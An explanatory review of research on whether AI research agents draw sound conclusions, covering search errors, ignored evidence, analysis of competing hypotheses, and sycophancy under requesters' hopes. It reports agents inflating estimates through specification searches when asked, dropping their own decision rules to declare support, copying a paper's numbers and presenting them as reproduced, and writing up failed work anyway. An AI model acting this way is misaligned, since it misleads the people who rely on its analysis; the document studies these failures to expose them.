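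A comparison like Xiao and Yu's is more informative. The council could submit its question twice, once on its own and once with a guess at the answer, and see whether the conclusion changes. If it does, the council should be able to tell from the two trajectories whether the agent searched for different things, opened different pages or interpreted the same pages differently. Agents also vary from run to run, so a single pair of runs proves little. A conclusion that stays the same may still be wrong, as Opus 5's sensitivity to the order of results shows.

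### Longer documents and larger collections

Xiao and Yu's documents are typically 17 or 18 words long, and real search engines don't work only by keyword. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) used a more realistic collection of about 100,000 documents, with questions from BrowseComp. They recorded a wrong answer that a model had given from memory, put it into the conversation, and asked the question again.

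In one experiment, models had no search tool but received passages containing the right answer. The accuracy of Nemotron-3-Nano, a small open model from Nvidia, fell 16.1 points when the conversation showed it confidently giving the wrong answer earlier. It fell 32.9 points when a user insisted on that answer and asked for confirmation. The same insistence lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b by 12.6 points, more often because it declined to answer than because it repeated the error. The user's message was more forceful than the model's earlier answer, so the larger loss may come from the wording as well as from who was speaking.

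The other experiments tested the search itself. When Pagadala and colleagues listed 20 results per search instead of five, the share of answer-containing documents that the agents found rose by 8.6 points, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. Even when the right page was first in the results, Nemotron and Qwen3.5 often didn't open it. Placing the decisive passage directly in the prompt raised accuracy much more, by 51 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron compared with an uninformative passage, though these figures come from only about 25 questions. In 19 of 51 runs, Nemotron had the passage in its prompt but kept searching until its budget ran out and gave no answer.

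### Evidence that changes nothing

Agents that run experiments also leave contrary results unused. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 25,000 runs by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b on tasks such as identifying a chemical from test results. The agent obtained a result and did not use it in 68 per cent of runs, made a claim it never tested in 53 per cent, and revised a belief in response to a contradictory result in only 26 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the runs, so these figures include its labelling errors.

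Inattention seems a likelier explanation than confirmation bias for many of the cases in which agents ignored a result. They did so at a rate of 82 per cent in tasks that mainly required carrying out a known procedure, and 60 per cent in tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses. If the agents had been protecting a favoured hypothesis, one would expect the higher rate in the hypothesis-testing tasks.

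*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) gives more direct evidence that agents keep conclusions the data don't support. Researchers altered biological data so that the evidence for the expected answer disappeared. Claude agents noticed the loss but still earned 77 per cent of the benchmark's credit for that answer. The answer often stayed the same when the researchers reversed the evidence, too. In most of the runs that kept the answer, the agents never mentioned a conflict between the data and established knowledge, which a biologist might reasonably give as a reason to distrust the data. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), a test on open research problems, GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that it had not met its scientific objectives but wrote the paper anyway.

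One possible remedy is to make the agent record its beliefs. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a protocol in which an agent states each hypothesis with a probability, tests it and ties every change in the probability to a piece of evidence. The hypotheses it later supported and those it later rejected had largely overlapping starting probabilities, so the first guesses did not determine the verdicts. But the agent chose all the probabilities itself, and its record may not match what produced its conclusion.

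An agent may also fail to recognize that a result counts against its hypothesis. In simulated experiments where agents had to find the cause of a fault, *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) found that most runs contained the evidence needed to tell the rival causes apart. The agents could interpret that evidence when they saw it in isolation, and they could revise their hypotheses. They could also find it in a full experimental record once the researchers told them what results to expect from each cause, but they could not work out those expected results themselves.

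To answer the council's question, the agent would have to work out that admissions should fall more than in similar cities without a zone if the zone succeeded, whereas a mild winter should lower them everywhere. Otherwise, it would have no reason to look up the other cities, even if its instructions told it to search for contrary evidence.

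## Does comparing rival hypotheses improve the conclusion?

In analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), an analyst works out what each possible explanation predicts and compares the predictions with the evidence. Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, developed the procedure and published it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). In the book's chapter on ACH, he writes that most analysts pick the answer they suspect is right, check whether the evidence fits it, and stop if it does, often missing that the same evidence fits other answers.

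### The eight steps

Suppose a checker wants to know why asthma admissions fell by 12 per cent after the council's low-emission zone opened. The first step is to list the possible explanations, preferably with people from different backgrounds. They might suggest that the zone worked, that the winter was mild, or that the hospitals changed how they record asthma.

Heuer advises analysts to keep a hypothesis that is merely unproven and reject only those with positive evidence against them. Before India tested a nuclear weapon in 1998, US intelligence had reported no indication that it would do so soon. If India was hiding its preparations, analysts should not have expected to see any sign of them. Similarly, the absence of studies showing a change in hospital records means little if nobody would have published such a study.

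The second step is to list the evidence and arguments, including assumptions and anything expected but missing. In the third step, the checker puts the hypotheses across the top of a matrix and the evidence down the side. The checker then takes one item at a time and marks it as consistent (C), inconsistent (I) or not applicable for each hypothesis.

| Evidence | The zone worked | Mild winter | New recording rules |
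|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions fell by 12 per cent | C | C | C |
| Similar cities without a zone had no fall | C | I | C |
| Sales of asthma inhalers fell too | C | C | I |

The first row fits every hypothesis, so it does not help the checker choose between them. Heuer compares such evidence to a high temperature, which shows a doctor that a patient is ill but not which illness the patient has. Diagnostic evidence is much more probable under one hypothesis than under its rivals. The fourth step is to remove the rows that are not diagnostic, keep a separate record of them, and reword or add hypotheses if necessary.

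The fifth step is to read down the columns and rank the hypotheses by how much evidence counts against them. Here the zone hypothesis has no inconsistent items, and the other two have one each. The sixth step is to ask how the ranking would change if an important item were wrong. If the comparison cities had a colder winter, the second row would no longer count against the mild-winter hypothesis, which would then tie with the zone hypothesis. The checker should look up the weather in those cities before relying on the result.

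The seventh step is to report how likely each hypothesis is, including the rejected ones, and the eighth is to name future events that would change the conclusion. For example, the council should have doubts about the zone if admissions return to their old level in the next cold winter.

### Why count the evidence against?

Heuer argues that no amount of consistent evidence can prove a hypothesis, because it may also fit rival hypotheses, but that one clearly inconsistent item may be enough to reject a hypothesis. Rejecting a hypothesis on one item is sound when that item would be almost impossible if the hypothesis were true. For example, if admissions fell before the zone opened and before anyone had prepared for it, the zone did not cause that fall.

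Most evidence is less decisive, and then the rule can discard useful information. Suppose a checker has ten independent items, each 90 per cent likely if the zone worked and 60 per cent likely if a mild winter caused the fall. All ten are consistent with both hypotheses, so the count of inconsistencies is zero for each. But each item has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of the zone, and together they give a ratio of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If the two hypotheses started out equally likely, the probability that the zone worked would now be 98 per cent.

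### When the count picks the wrong hypothesis

Counting can also favour the less likely hypothesis. Suppose the inhaler sales have ruled out new recording rules as an explanation, and the checker considers the other two equally likely at first. The table shows how probable three items of evidence are under each.

| Evidence | If the zone worked (H1) | If a mild winter caused the fall (H2) | Likelihood ratio |
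|---|---|---|---|
| Similar cities without a zone had no fall | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Most of the fall came in winter | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2/3 |
| Flu admissions fell too | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2/3 |

If the checker marks an item as inconsistent whenever its probability under a hypothesis is below 0.5, H1 has two inconsistent items and H2 has one, so this count favours H2. But multiplying the likelihood ratios instead gives 9 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4, which means odds of 4 to 1 in favour of H1, or a probability of 80 per cent.

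The count goes wrong because it gives the strong first item the same weight as each weak one. Heuer warns that the count gives only a rough ranking, and he allows a double minus for strong evidence. Here a double minus would produce a 2–2 tie. To match the calculation, the first item would need about 5.4 times the weight of each other item (log 9 / log 1.5).

Heuer also offers the option of writing in each cell how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. The multiplication requires these probabilities. Either way, he tells the analyst, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision."

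The multiplication assumes that the items are independent under each hypothesis, meaning that once the checker knows which explanation is right, learning that one item is true does not change the probability of another. This is doubtful here because a winter with little flu could both lower flu admissions and concentrate the fall in asthma in the winter months. If the second and third items always occurred together, they would count only once. The odds would then be 9 × 2/3 = 6, and H1 would have a probability of 86 per cent.

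Counting has the same weakness, since it may give H1 two marks for one fact. A checker should combine linked items into one row, especially if they come from the same study.

### Trials with people

*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) tested this method (ACH) on 50 analysts in training at a British intelligence organization, who had worked as analysts for 14 months on average. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to a half-day of ACH training and told them to use the method. The other half had no ACH training.

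The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They received 12 items of evidence, such as the language he spoke, and the probability of each item for a member of each tribe. They also received each tribe's share of the population. The right answer was the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46 per cent. In the ACH group, 36 per cent chose it, compared with 33 per cent of the other analysts. With so few analysts, the true effect of ACH could be anywhere from about 24 percentage points worse to 29 points better.

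Only 12 per cent of the ACH group used the base rates, compared with 52 per cent of the untrained group. The Acanda tribe had 5 per cent of the population and the Conda had 30 per cent. The evidence alone favours the two tribes almost equally, since dividing each tribe's final probability by its share of the population gives 1.6 for the Acanda and 1.5 for the Conda. An analyst who weighed all 12 items perfectly but ignored the base rates would have had to guess between them. ACH has no step for base rates. An analyst could add them as a row, but marking each tribe C or I wouldn't show that one is six times as large as the other.

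The training did change how the analysts worked, as these percentages show:

| | ACH group | Untrained group |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all the relevant evidence | 92 | 68 |
| Considered how diagnostic the evidence was | 80 | 32 |
| Tested how sensitive the conclusion was | 60 | 4 |
| Scored the evidence consistently | 4 | 44 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own earlier scoring | 64 | 100 |

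The last two figures for the untrained group cover only the analysts whose notes allowed the comparison (9 and 16, respectively). Still, the results suggest that ACH made analysts more thorough without making their scoring more consistent.

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) analysed the probabilities that analysts gave in the same experiment. The ACH group's probabilities were less coherent and slightly less accurate. These two papers are not independent evidence, because they study the same analysts.

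Karvetski and Mandel (2020) used less tidy evidence in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*. They asked 227 Canadian graduates recruited online whether the suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. Each case had a background check with a verdict such as "likely" and reports from two informants with Admiralty grades. One group used an imitation of a common ACH program, and the other used no particular method.

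The cases had no correct answers, so Karvetski and Mandel measured coherence, meaning whether a person's judgements agreed with one another. Participants were told that a suspect was either a gang member or a street artist, so anyone who gave a 70 per cent chance that he was a gang member should have given a 30 per cent chance that he was a street artist. The researchers also swapped the evidence between pairs of cases to see whether the probabilities swapped too. They asked participants beforehand how reliable they considered each grade, and calculated what those answers implied for each case.

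The ACH group did no better on any of these tests. In both groups, the probabilities of the two explanations tended to add up to more than 100 per cent, and people changed their minds too little in response to the evidence. ACH users also treated neutral evidence as favouring one side. Incoherent probabilities cannot all be right, although a person can be coherent and still be wrong.

Karvetski and Mandel also describe an experiment they ran with Irwin, in which ACH users treated two perfectly correlated items as independent evidence. Making the overlap more obvious strengthened this tendency. This is worrying for web research, where several pages often repeat one source.

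Two other trials tested confirmation bias more directly. Whitesmith (2019) found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people saw the evidence, according to Karvetski and Mandel. In 2008, Lehner and colleagues at the research organization MITRE tested 24 participants in four conditions. Participants first saw evidence that favoured one hypothesis and later saw evidence that did not. The researchers measured confirmation bias by checking whether participants who were more confident in the favoured hypothesis also saw more support for it in the later evidence. ACH reduced this bias among people with no experience as analysts but not among experienced analysts, who had shown less of it to begin with. Dhami and colleagues add that ACH did not seem to make anyone more willing to switch hypotheses.

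### How defenders reply

The trial results may reflect poor training more than flaws in ACH. Only 5 of the 25 trained analysts followed ACH's rule of ranking the tribes by inconsistent evidence alone, and most of the others also counted consistent evidence. Half a day of training may be too short to change a habit. But a method is also at fault if trained professionals don't follow it, and longer training might not help. Dhami and colleagues cite a study in which army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions. The rule itself may also be the problem, because it discards information that the analysts who counted both kinds of evidence were using.

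Another reply is that ACH works best in groups, where a matrix can show people which item they disagree about. There is little evidence for or against this. Convertino and colleagues (2008) studied nine groups of three students using a collaborative version of ACH. Confirmation bias appeared in every group and was stronger when the members started with similar beliefs. Because every group used ACH, the study could not show whether the method helped. It does suggest that a team needs members who disagree.

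Defenders also value ACH as a record of the analyst's reasoning. The US National Academies say such methods aim to document reasoning and improve teamwork. A reader who disagrees with a conclusion can find the row responsible for it, which is much harder in an essay. However, 9 of the 25 trained analysts reached conclusions that did not match their own matrices. Heuer tells analysts in that situation to add whatever the matrix left out. Until they do, the matrix does not show how they reached their conclusion.

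The strongest reason not to dismiss ACH is that these experiments left out its early steps. The analysts in the tribe experiment already had all four hypotheses and all the relevant evidence, and the graduates in the graffiti experiment had both explanations. A research agent has to think of the explanations and find the evidence itself. Listing a mild winter as a rival explanation could lead the council's agent to look up other cities, even if it then scored the matrix badly.

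The untrained analysts were instructed to consider how likely all the hypotheses were and to explain why they rejected the alternatives, and 14 of them drew an ACH-style matrix without being asked. The trial therefore compared ACH with a simpler structured comparison, rather than with judgments that ignored the alternatives.

### What happens when models use ACH?

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentCDM*, tested a prompt based on analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on five older models. A model answered each multiple-choice question several times, then read its answers and made a final choice. With the ACH prompt, the model was told to build a matrix of hypotheses and evidence, choose the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, and then try to refute that choice, whereas in the comparison version it was only told to decide.

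Across three tests, the models averaged about 66 per cent both when they answered alone and with the plain prompt, and 67.9 per cent with the ACH prompt. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test with up to ten options per question, their accuracy in per cent was:

| Model | Alone | Plain prompt | ACH prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 47.4 | 48.3 | 48.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2 | 40.8 | 42.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 32.5 | 31.7 | 31.5 |
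| Qwen-2-72B | 49.2 | 51.1 | 53.4 |
| GPT-4 | 69.0 | 71.2 | 64.2 |

GPT-4, the strongest model, scored 7 points lower with the ACH prompt than with the plain one. The ACH prompt may have led it to abandon correct answers, but the scores do not show why it did worse.

The researchers also trained a small Qwen model to make the final choice, first with the full ACH instructions and then with less and less guidance. This raised the average to 77.5 per cent. But the training rewarded correct answers as well as ACH-style reasoning, so some of the gain may come from ordinary practice at answering questions. A version with only the first stage of training did worse than a plain prompt on all three tests (49.4 against 52.5 per cent on MMLU-Pro, for example). Zhao and colleagues conclude that following the procedure rigidly makes a model worse at generalizing.

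Multiple-choice questions and the tribe task both supply the hypotheses. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether models can come up with their own. Its 988 cases are based on scientific papers, financial filings, and reports on computer failures and accidents, with the conclusions removed. Fifteen models proposed explanations or predictions, and a model judge compared the proposals in pairs to rate each model.

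Each model worked once without special techniques and once with a library of 12 to choose from. The library included ACH, brainstorming, arguing against the leading hypothesis, and assuming that hypothesis is wrong and working out why. The results are for whatever combination each model chose, so they don't show the effect of ACH alone.

The effect on the ratings ranged from a gain of 88 points for Kimi K2.5 to a loss of 58 for Claude Opus 4.6. Nine models improved and six got worse, and the average change was almost zero. But the effect depended on the kind of case. In finance, computer failures and accidents, 11 of the 15 models improved, and ratings rose by 25 points on average across all 15. In the three scientific fields, 12 models got worse, and ratings fell by 25 points on average.

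This may be because models could propose several hypotheses in the first group of cases but only one in the scientific cases, so techniques for producing alternatives had less chance to help. Zhong and colleagues also found that in some runs a model developed several good ideas and then left most of them out of its final answer. The fields differ in other ways too, and the judge assessed how good the hypotheses looked, not whether they were true.

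ACH could in principle help agents that ignore evidence they already have. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* reports that in its simulated experiments, 91 per cent of runs produced evidence that could distinguish the rival causes before the agent gave its diagnosis. Only 30 per cent of those runs ended with the right diagnosis. An ACH matrix would make the agent compare each result with each cause. But the agent must first work out what each cause predicts, and the matrix won't correct a mistake at that step.

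*LLM-as-an-Investigator* (Marozzo and Liò, 2026) describes a system that looks for evidence that distinguishes between possible causes of a technical fault before choosing one. The system records its hypotheses and evidence, keeps unresolved alternatives, and checks the final choice in a separate step. The tests use cases from 303 technical forum threads and include misleading guesses from users. A system like this can ask the user for a missing fact, whereas a matrix made after the search can only rearrange what the agent has already found.

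### Does one model filling every cell add independent judgement?

If one model fills in all 50 cells of a matrix with five hypotheses and ten items of evidence, its judgements are not independent, because one misunderstanding can affect many cells. For example, if the model wrongly assumes that the comparison cities had the same weather as the council's city, it may misjudge every item that involves those cities. The same model probably also chose the hypotheses, found the evidence and decided which items to leave out.

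Running the model again may not help much, because it may repeat its errors. Suppose it chooses the right one of two equally likely hypotheses 70 per cent of the time. If three runs made independent errors and all chose the zone, the odds in its favour would be (0.7 ÷ 0.3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, a probability of 93 per cent. If all three runs always made the same errors, the probability would stay at 70 per cent.

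Some systems try to make the runs differ more. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a system for finding software faults in autonomous heavy vehicles. Several model analysts work in separate sessions and use different methods. For example, one builds a timeline and a causal graph, while another concentrates on the code. Each must give at least one piece of evidence against its explanation or state that it found none. If analysts using different methods arrive at the same fault, the system counts this as corroboration.

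Running the analysts in separate sessions stops them from copying each other, and using different methods may expose different mistakes. But they still examine the same incident, and if they use the same model, they may miss the same things. Their agreement is some evidence for a conclusion, but how strong it is depends on how often they reach the same wrong conclusion.

A developer can measure how much a second analyst adds by giving both analysts questions with known answers. If each gets 30 out of 100 wrong and their errors are independent, there should be about 9 questions that both get wrong. If there are 25, the second analyst adds little.

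The *AgentCDM* results suggest that mixing models helps. When the small model Qwen-7B-Instruct used the ACH prompt to choose among answers from one model at a time, it averaged 48.5 per cent on MMLU-Pro. When it chose among three answers drawn at random from five models' outputs, it scored 55.9 per cent. If the single-model answers came from the same five models, the average quality of the answers should have been about the same in both tests, but a mixed set is more likely to contain at least one correct answer. The deciding model still has to recognize the correct answer, and Zhao and colleagues found that adding agents improved GPT-4's performance but worsened Mistral-7B's.

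A person can add a more independent judgement without filling in the whole matrix. In the council's case, the checker could estimate how probable the evidence about similar cities is under each hypothesis before looking at the model's marks for that row. If the estimates and the marks differ, the checker should open that row's sources first, because the conclusion depends most on that row.

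## Do agents reach the conclusion the requester wants?

Even after an agent has gathered and compared the evidence, the requester's wishes can affect its verdict. Many researchers would call this sycophancy, but Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that the term has no consistent definition. It also covers excessive praise and withheld criticism, which need not change a conclusion. A requester deciding whether to believe a verdict needs a narrower concept that she can measure.

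### The paired-request test

In a paired-request test, an agent receives the same evidence with two requests that differ only in the requester's stated hope. One request could say that the council hopes the zone worked, and the other that it hopes the zone failed. Since an agent's answers vary from run to run, the tester repeats each request many times and calculates:

Shift = share of runs that find the zone worked when the council hopes it did − share that find it worked when the council hopes it failed

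The shift is near zero for an agent that ignores what the requester hopes to find, even if all its verdicts are wrong, and 100 percentage points for an agent that always agrees with the requester. Comparing the answers with those given to a neutral request shows which of the two hopes changed them.

With few runs, only a large difference between requests can be distinguished from chance. If an agent concludes that the zone worked in 2 of 20 runs under one request, it must do so in at least 9 of 20 under the other for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

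The evidence also has to stay the same. This is hard when the agent searches the web, because a wrong guess in the request can change what the agent finds. Most experiments on this question therefore give the agent a dataset or a table of results.

### When an opinion is evidence

A requester's belief should influence an agent more than a hope does, because the requester may know something. Suppose a councillor has seen the hospital's unpublished figures and is twice as likely to say "the zone worked" if it did as if it didn't. Her opinion then has a likelihood ratio of 2, so an agent that was 50 per cent confident that the zone worked should become 67 per cent confident. If it moves to 90 per cent, it is treating her opinion as if the ratio were 9. If she only hopes the zone worked, the agent should barely change its estimate, since she would probably hope so whether or not it had.

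*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) separates the two kinds of movement by asking a model for a probability three times. The first request contains no opinion, the second attributes an opinion to a person with a randomly chosen first name, and the third attributes the same opinion to the user. The change from the first answer to the second roughly measures how much the model uses anyone's opinion as evidence. Any further change in the third answer counts as sycophancy.

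They measure each change in log odds, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the model's probability. Adding to the log odds multiplies the odds, so the table shows their average results as multipliers, where 1 means no change. The questions were about how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral and whether a culture would accept it.

| Model | Odds multiplied for a stranger's opinion | Further multiplied for the user's |
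|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.96 | 3.20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.92 | 1.87 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.30 | 1.42 |
| Phi-4 14B | 1.20 | 1.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.38 | 1.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.09 | 1.07 |

Starting from 50 per cent, the extra movement towards an opinion when it came from the user rather than a stranger would take the smallest Llama model to 76 per cent and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 52 per cent. GPT-4o mini moved a fair amount in total, but about four-fifths of that movement also occurred when the opinion came from a stranger. A test that compared only the request without an opinion and the request with the user's opinion would have counted all of GPT-4o mini's movement as sycophancy.

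The stranger is an imperfect control. A user who asks about her own city probably knows more than someone called Emma, so some extra movement could be reasonable. But Atwell and colleagues suspect that mentioning only one person's opinion hints at what the user thinks, in which case some of the movement for the stranger is sycophancy too. The models were also small or older, and none was working as a research agent.

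Sycophancy can even make an answer more accurate. Suppose a model's own probabilities imply that new evidence should raise its estimate from 50 to 75 per cent, but it moves only to 65. A user's opinion that pushes it to 75 then corrects the error by accident. Atwell and colleagues found smaller errors in such cases for all six models. This is largely to be expected, since raising an estimate that is too low reduces the error unless it rises too far. Accuracy on questions where the user happens to be right therefore cannot rule out sycophancy.

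The researchers also trained the smallest Llama model to give probabilities consistent with its own earlier ones. In the version trained on worked examples, the extra multiplier for the user fell from 3.20 to 1.13, but the multiplier for the stranger rose from 0.96 to 1.93. Opinions still had a large effect on the model, but whether they came from the user or a stranger made less difference.

### Requests for a significant result

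In data analysis, a requester usually hopes for a statistically significant result (one that would be unlikely if there were no real effect). An analyst can often find one by trying enough specifications (combinations of variables, sample and statistical method).

An agent can report a link that may be due to chance even when it has no particular conclusion to aim for. Kucharski, in *The era of the statisticAIn?*, gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a behavioural dataset on 100 people and asked whether it contained any interesting patterns. The agent compared all the pairs of variables and reported that more educated people had fewer leisure activities, with a p-value of 0.019. If those two variables were unrelated, a test of that pair alone would show a link at least this strong in 1.9 per cent of datasets. If the agent made 50 independent comparisons of unrelated variables, the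 chance of finding at least one such link would be 62 per cent.

In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (February 2026), Asher, Malzahn and colleagues tested whether deliberate pressure would change agents' results. They ran 640 sessions in which Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reanalysed data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. According to Balani and Panda's *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), the agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary requests and even when the user openly asked for statistically significant results. The agents refused such demands as scientific misconduct.

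The exception was a request that presented the search for a larger effect as a legitimate part of the analysis. Both agents then searched systematically through specifications and reported inflated estimates. The amount of inflation depended on how many choices the study's design left open. The agents' refusals therefore seem to have depended on their recognizing a request as improper, which is weak protection against a requester who sincerely believes her request is good practice.

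### The same estimates with a different verdict

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) examined the numbers an agent produces separately from the conclusion it draws from them. They had Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using survey data that 73 human teams had already analysed. In each run, the agent planned the analysis, wrote and ran the code, and wrote a conclusion.

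Each agent did this 20 times with each of three requests. The first was neutral. The second told the agent that it was a social scientist who believed the hypothesis and favoured tougher immigration laws. The third, a confirmatory request, told it to explore defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the hypothesis. In the table, a supporting estimate is a significant one in the predicted direction. The percentages for the stated-belief request come from an earlier draft by Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*.

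| Request | Claude Code: runs finding support (of 20) | Claude Code: supporting estimates (%) | Codex: runs finding support (of 20) | Codex: supporting estimates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 | 18.7 | 3 | 23.4 |
| Stated belief | 5 | 18.6 | 4 | 26.5 |
| Confirmatory | 18 | 26.0 | 5 | 24.7 |

The confirmatory request raised Claude Code's verdicts of support from 10 to 90 per cent, although its estimates barely changed and most remained insignificant. A reader who saw only the conclusions would think the two sets of runs used different data.

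Codex's verdicts hardly changed, but 20 runs per request are too few to rule out an effect, which could be anything from a fall of about 15 percentage points to a rise of about 35. The stated belief had no detectable effect on either agent's verdicts. However, that request assigned the belief to the agent, so it does not quite test what happens when a requester reveals her own belief.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's change mainly to missing decision rules. A decision rule sets in advance what would count as support, for example that at least four of six estimates must be negative and significant. Claude Code included an explicit rule in 11 of its 20 plans with the neutral request and in 8 with the confirmatory request.

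The number of runs with a rule fell only from 11 to eight, which can't account for 16 extra verdicts of support. Under the neutral request, none of the runs with a rule found support. Under the confirmatory request, 18 of the 20 runs did, including at least six of the eight with a rule. It's more likely that the agent stopped using its rules. Ten of the neutral conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, compared with two of the confirmatory ones.

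The researchers identified three runs in which Claude Code loosened its standard. In one, it adopted a new rule after seeing the results and declared the hypothesis supported because 16 of 18 estimates pointed in the predicted direction. This agreement is weak evidence because all 18 estimates came from overlapping data, so they were likely to point the same way even if there was no effect.

### Reproducing results from missing data

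*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the simpler job of running a study's original code on its original data and reporting the result. Its benchmark has 221 tasks from 54 papers. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 got 93.4 per cent right, and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex got 62.1 per cent.

Ten of the tasks were impossible because data or code were missing, and the correct answer was to say so. Both agents always did this when they had only the study's files. The researchers then added the published paper, and finally a request to look for results that matched it. The percentages of correct answers on the impossible tasks were:

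| What the agent received | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Code, data and the paper | 63.3 | 90.0 |
| Code, data, the paper and the confirmatory request | 70.0 | 60.0 |

When the agents went wrong, they tended to copy numbers from the paper and present them as reproduced. The researchers report that accuracy fell with the confirmatory request from 100 to 70 per cent for Claude Code and from 90 to 60 per cent for Codex, but those starting figures come from different conditions. Compared with providing the paper alone, adding the request lowered Codex's accuracy by 30 points and did not visibly lower Claude Code's, which had already dropped when it could see the expected answer. All these figures are rough because they come from ten tasks with three runs of each.

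The confirmatory request also raised Codex's accuracy across all 221 tasks, from 65.4 per cent with the paper alone to 74.1 per cent, because Codex gave up on far fewer tasks. A requester who wants an independent check could withhold the published result and still get some of that persistence by telling the agent to keep fixing the code.

### Harsh requests and hopeful requests

A requester can also push an agent towards doubt. In September 2026, Balani and Panda gave an unnamed model one of four summaries of a study's statistics and asked what the results showed. One summary had a real effect, and one had a difference that disappeared after allowing for response length (a confounded result). Another had no effect in a sample large enough to detect one, and the last had no detectable effect in a sample of 24, which was too small to settle the question.

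The model received each summary 30 times with each of four requests, which gave 480 responses. One request was neutral, one asked for complete honesty, one asked for a search for anything significant, and one asked for harsh criticism that ignored anything positive. A model judge compared each response with the correct interpretation. The first number in each cell is the percentage of responses with a wrong conclusion, and the number in brackets is the percentage whose tone was more positive or negative than the results justified.

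| Results | Neutral | Honest | Significance-seeking | Harsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0 (0) | 0 (10) | 3 (47) | 97 (100) |
| Confounded | 0 (7) | 0 (0) | 0 (13) | 0 (83) |
| No effect, large sample | 0 (0) | 0 (7) | 0 (90) | 7 (100) |
| No effect found, small sample | 3 (3) | 13 (7) | 100 (97) | 70 (100) |

With the harsh request, the model wrongly cast doubt on the real effect in 29 of 30 runs. It cited the sample size, the use of one model as both subject and judge, and the suspiciously similar effects across different tasks. Some of these objections may have been fair, since Balani and Panda made up the data and a careful human reviewer might also have questioned such uniform effects. Each row also depends on a single summary, so the model might have doubted a different real effect less often.

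When the request pressed for signs of significance in the small sample, the model usually refused to claim an effect, but in all 30 runs it presented the absence of an effect as well established, which a sample of 24 can't show. This error went against the requester's hope, so it isn't sycophancy. The model may have overcorrected for the pressure. If a council asked such an agent to find some benefit in a small pilot zone, the agent might confidently report that there was none.

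Balani and Panda stress these two combinations, which together account for only 59 of the 88 wrong conclusions. Another 21 came from harsh requests about the small sample. Balani and Panda also conclude that a confounded result protects against pressure. The model's responses to the significance-seeking request support this, since it never claimed an effect. Its responses to the harsh request don't, because the pressure was to dismiss a result that deserved dismissal.

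Asking for honesty made no clear difference. Four of 30 responses about the small sample were wrong with the request for honesty, compared with one with the neutral request, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

### Is it sycophancy to follow a one-sided instruction?

The confirmatory and harsh requests told the agent what to look for, as well as what the requester hoped to find, so an agent that complies may only be doing what it was asked. People commission one-sided work for good reasons. For example, a council may want the best case against its own zone before a public hearing. In their draft, Alizadeh and colleagues caution that Claude Code's verdicts are not evidence of intentional deception and may reflect how it follows instructions.

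But an agent can follow such an instruction without changing the verdict. It could write that the strongest case for the hypothesis rests on a quarter of the estimates and that the rest show no clear effect. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) accept that a helpful model might present results charitably or suggest further analyses, but argue that its estimates and judgements of significance should stay the same. Balani and Panda didn't ask for a false statement in any of their requests either. In the harsh one they asked for weaknesses, and the model could have listed them and still reported that the effect was real.

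Readers of the report also often don't see the instruction. If the council publishes the agent's conclusion, residents will read that the evidence supports the zone without knowing that the council asked for supporting evidence. The effect on them is the same whether the agent was being obedient or agreeable. A sensible standard is that the report should disclose the one-sided instruction and give the overall result alongside the case it was asked to make, so that readers can recognize it as advocacy.

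### Do more accurate models shift more?

In February 2026, Allen and Peterson tested whether better analysts are also harder to sway. They used 14 models: GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Mini, o3 and o4-mini; Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4; Gemini 3 Pro, 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash; and Grok-4 and Grok-4 Fast. The models analysed simulated prices from 50 hospitals, 18 of which had merged. The researchers had generated the data, so they knew the correct answer. Prices rose by 7 to 10 per cent in three departments and not at all in the other three, an average increase of about 4.2 per cent by the end.

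The models received three separate requests: to determine whether prices rose, to show that they did, and to show that they didn't. Most models answered each request 30 times, and the Gemini models 15 times. The total was 2,160 responses, including those for a second version of the data relabelled as retail sales.

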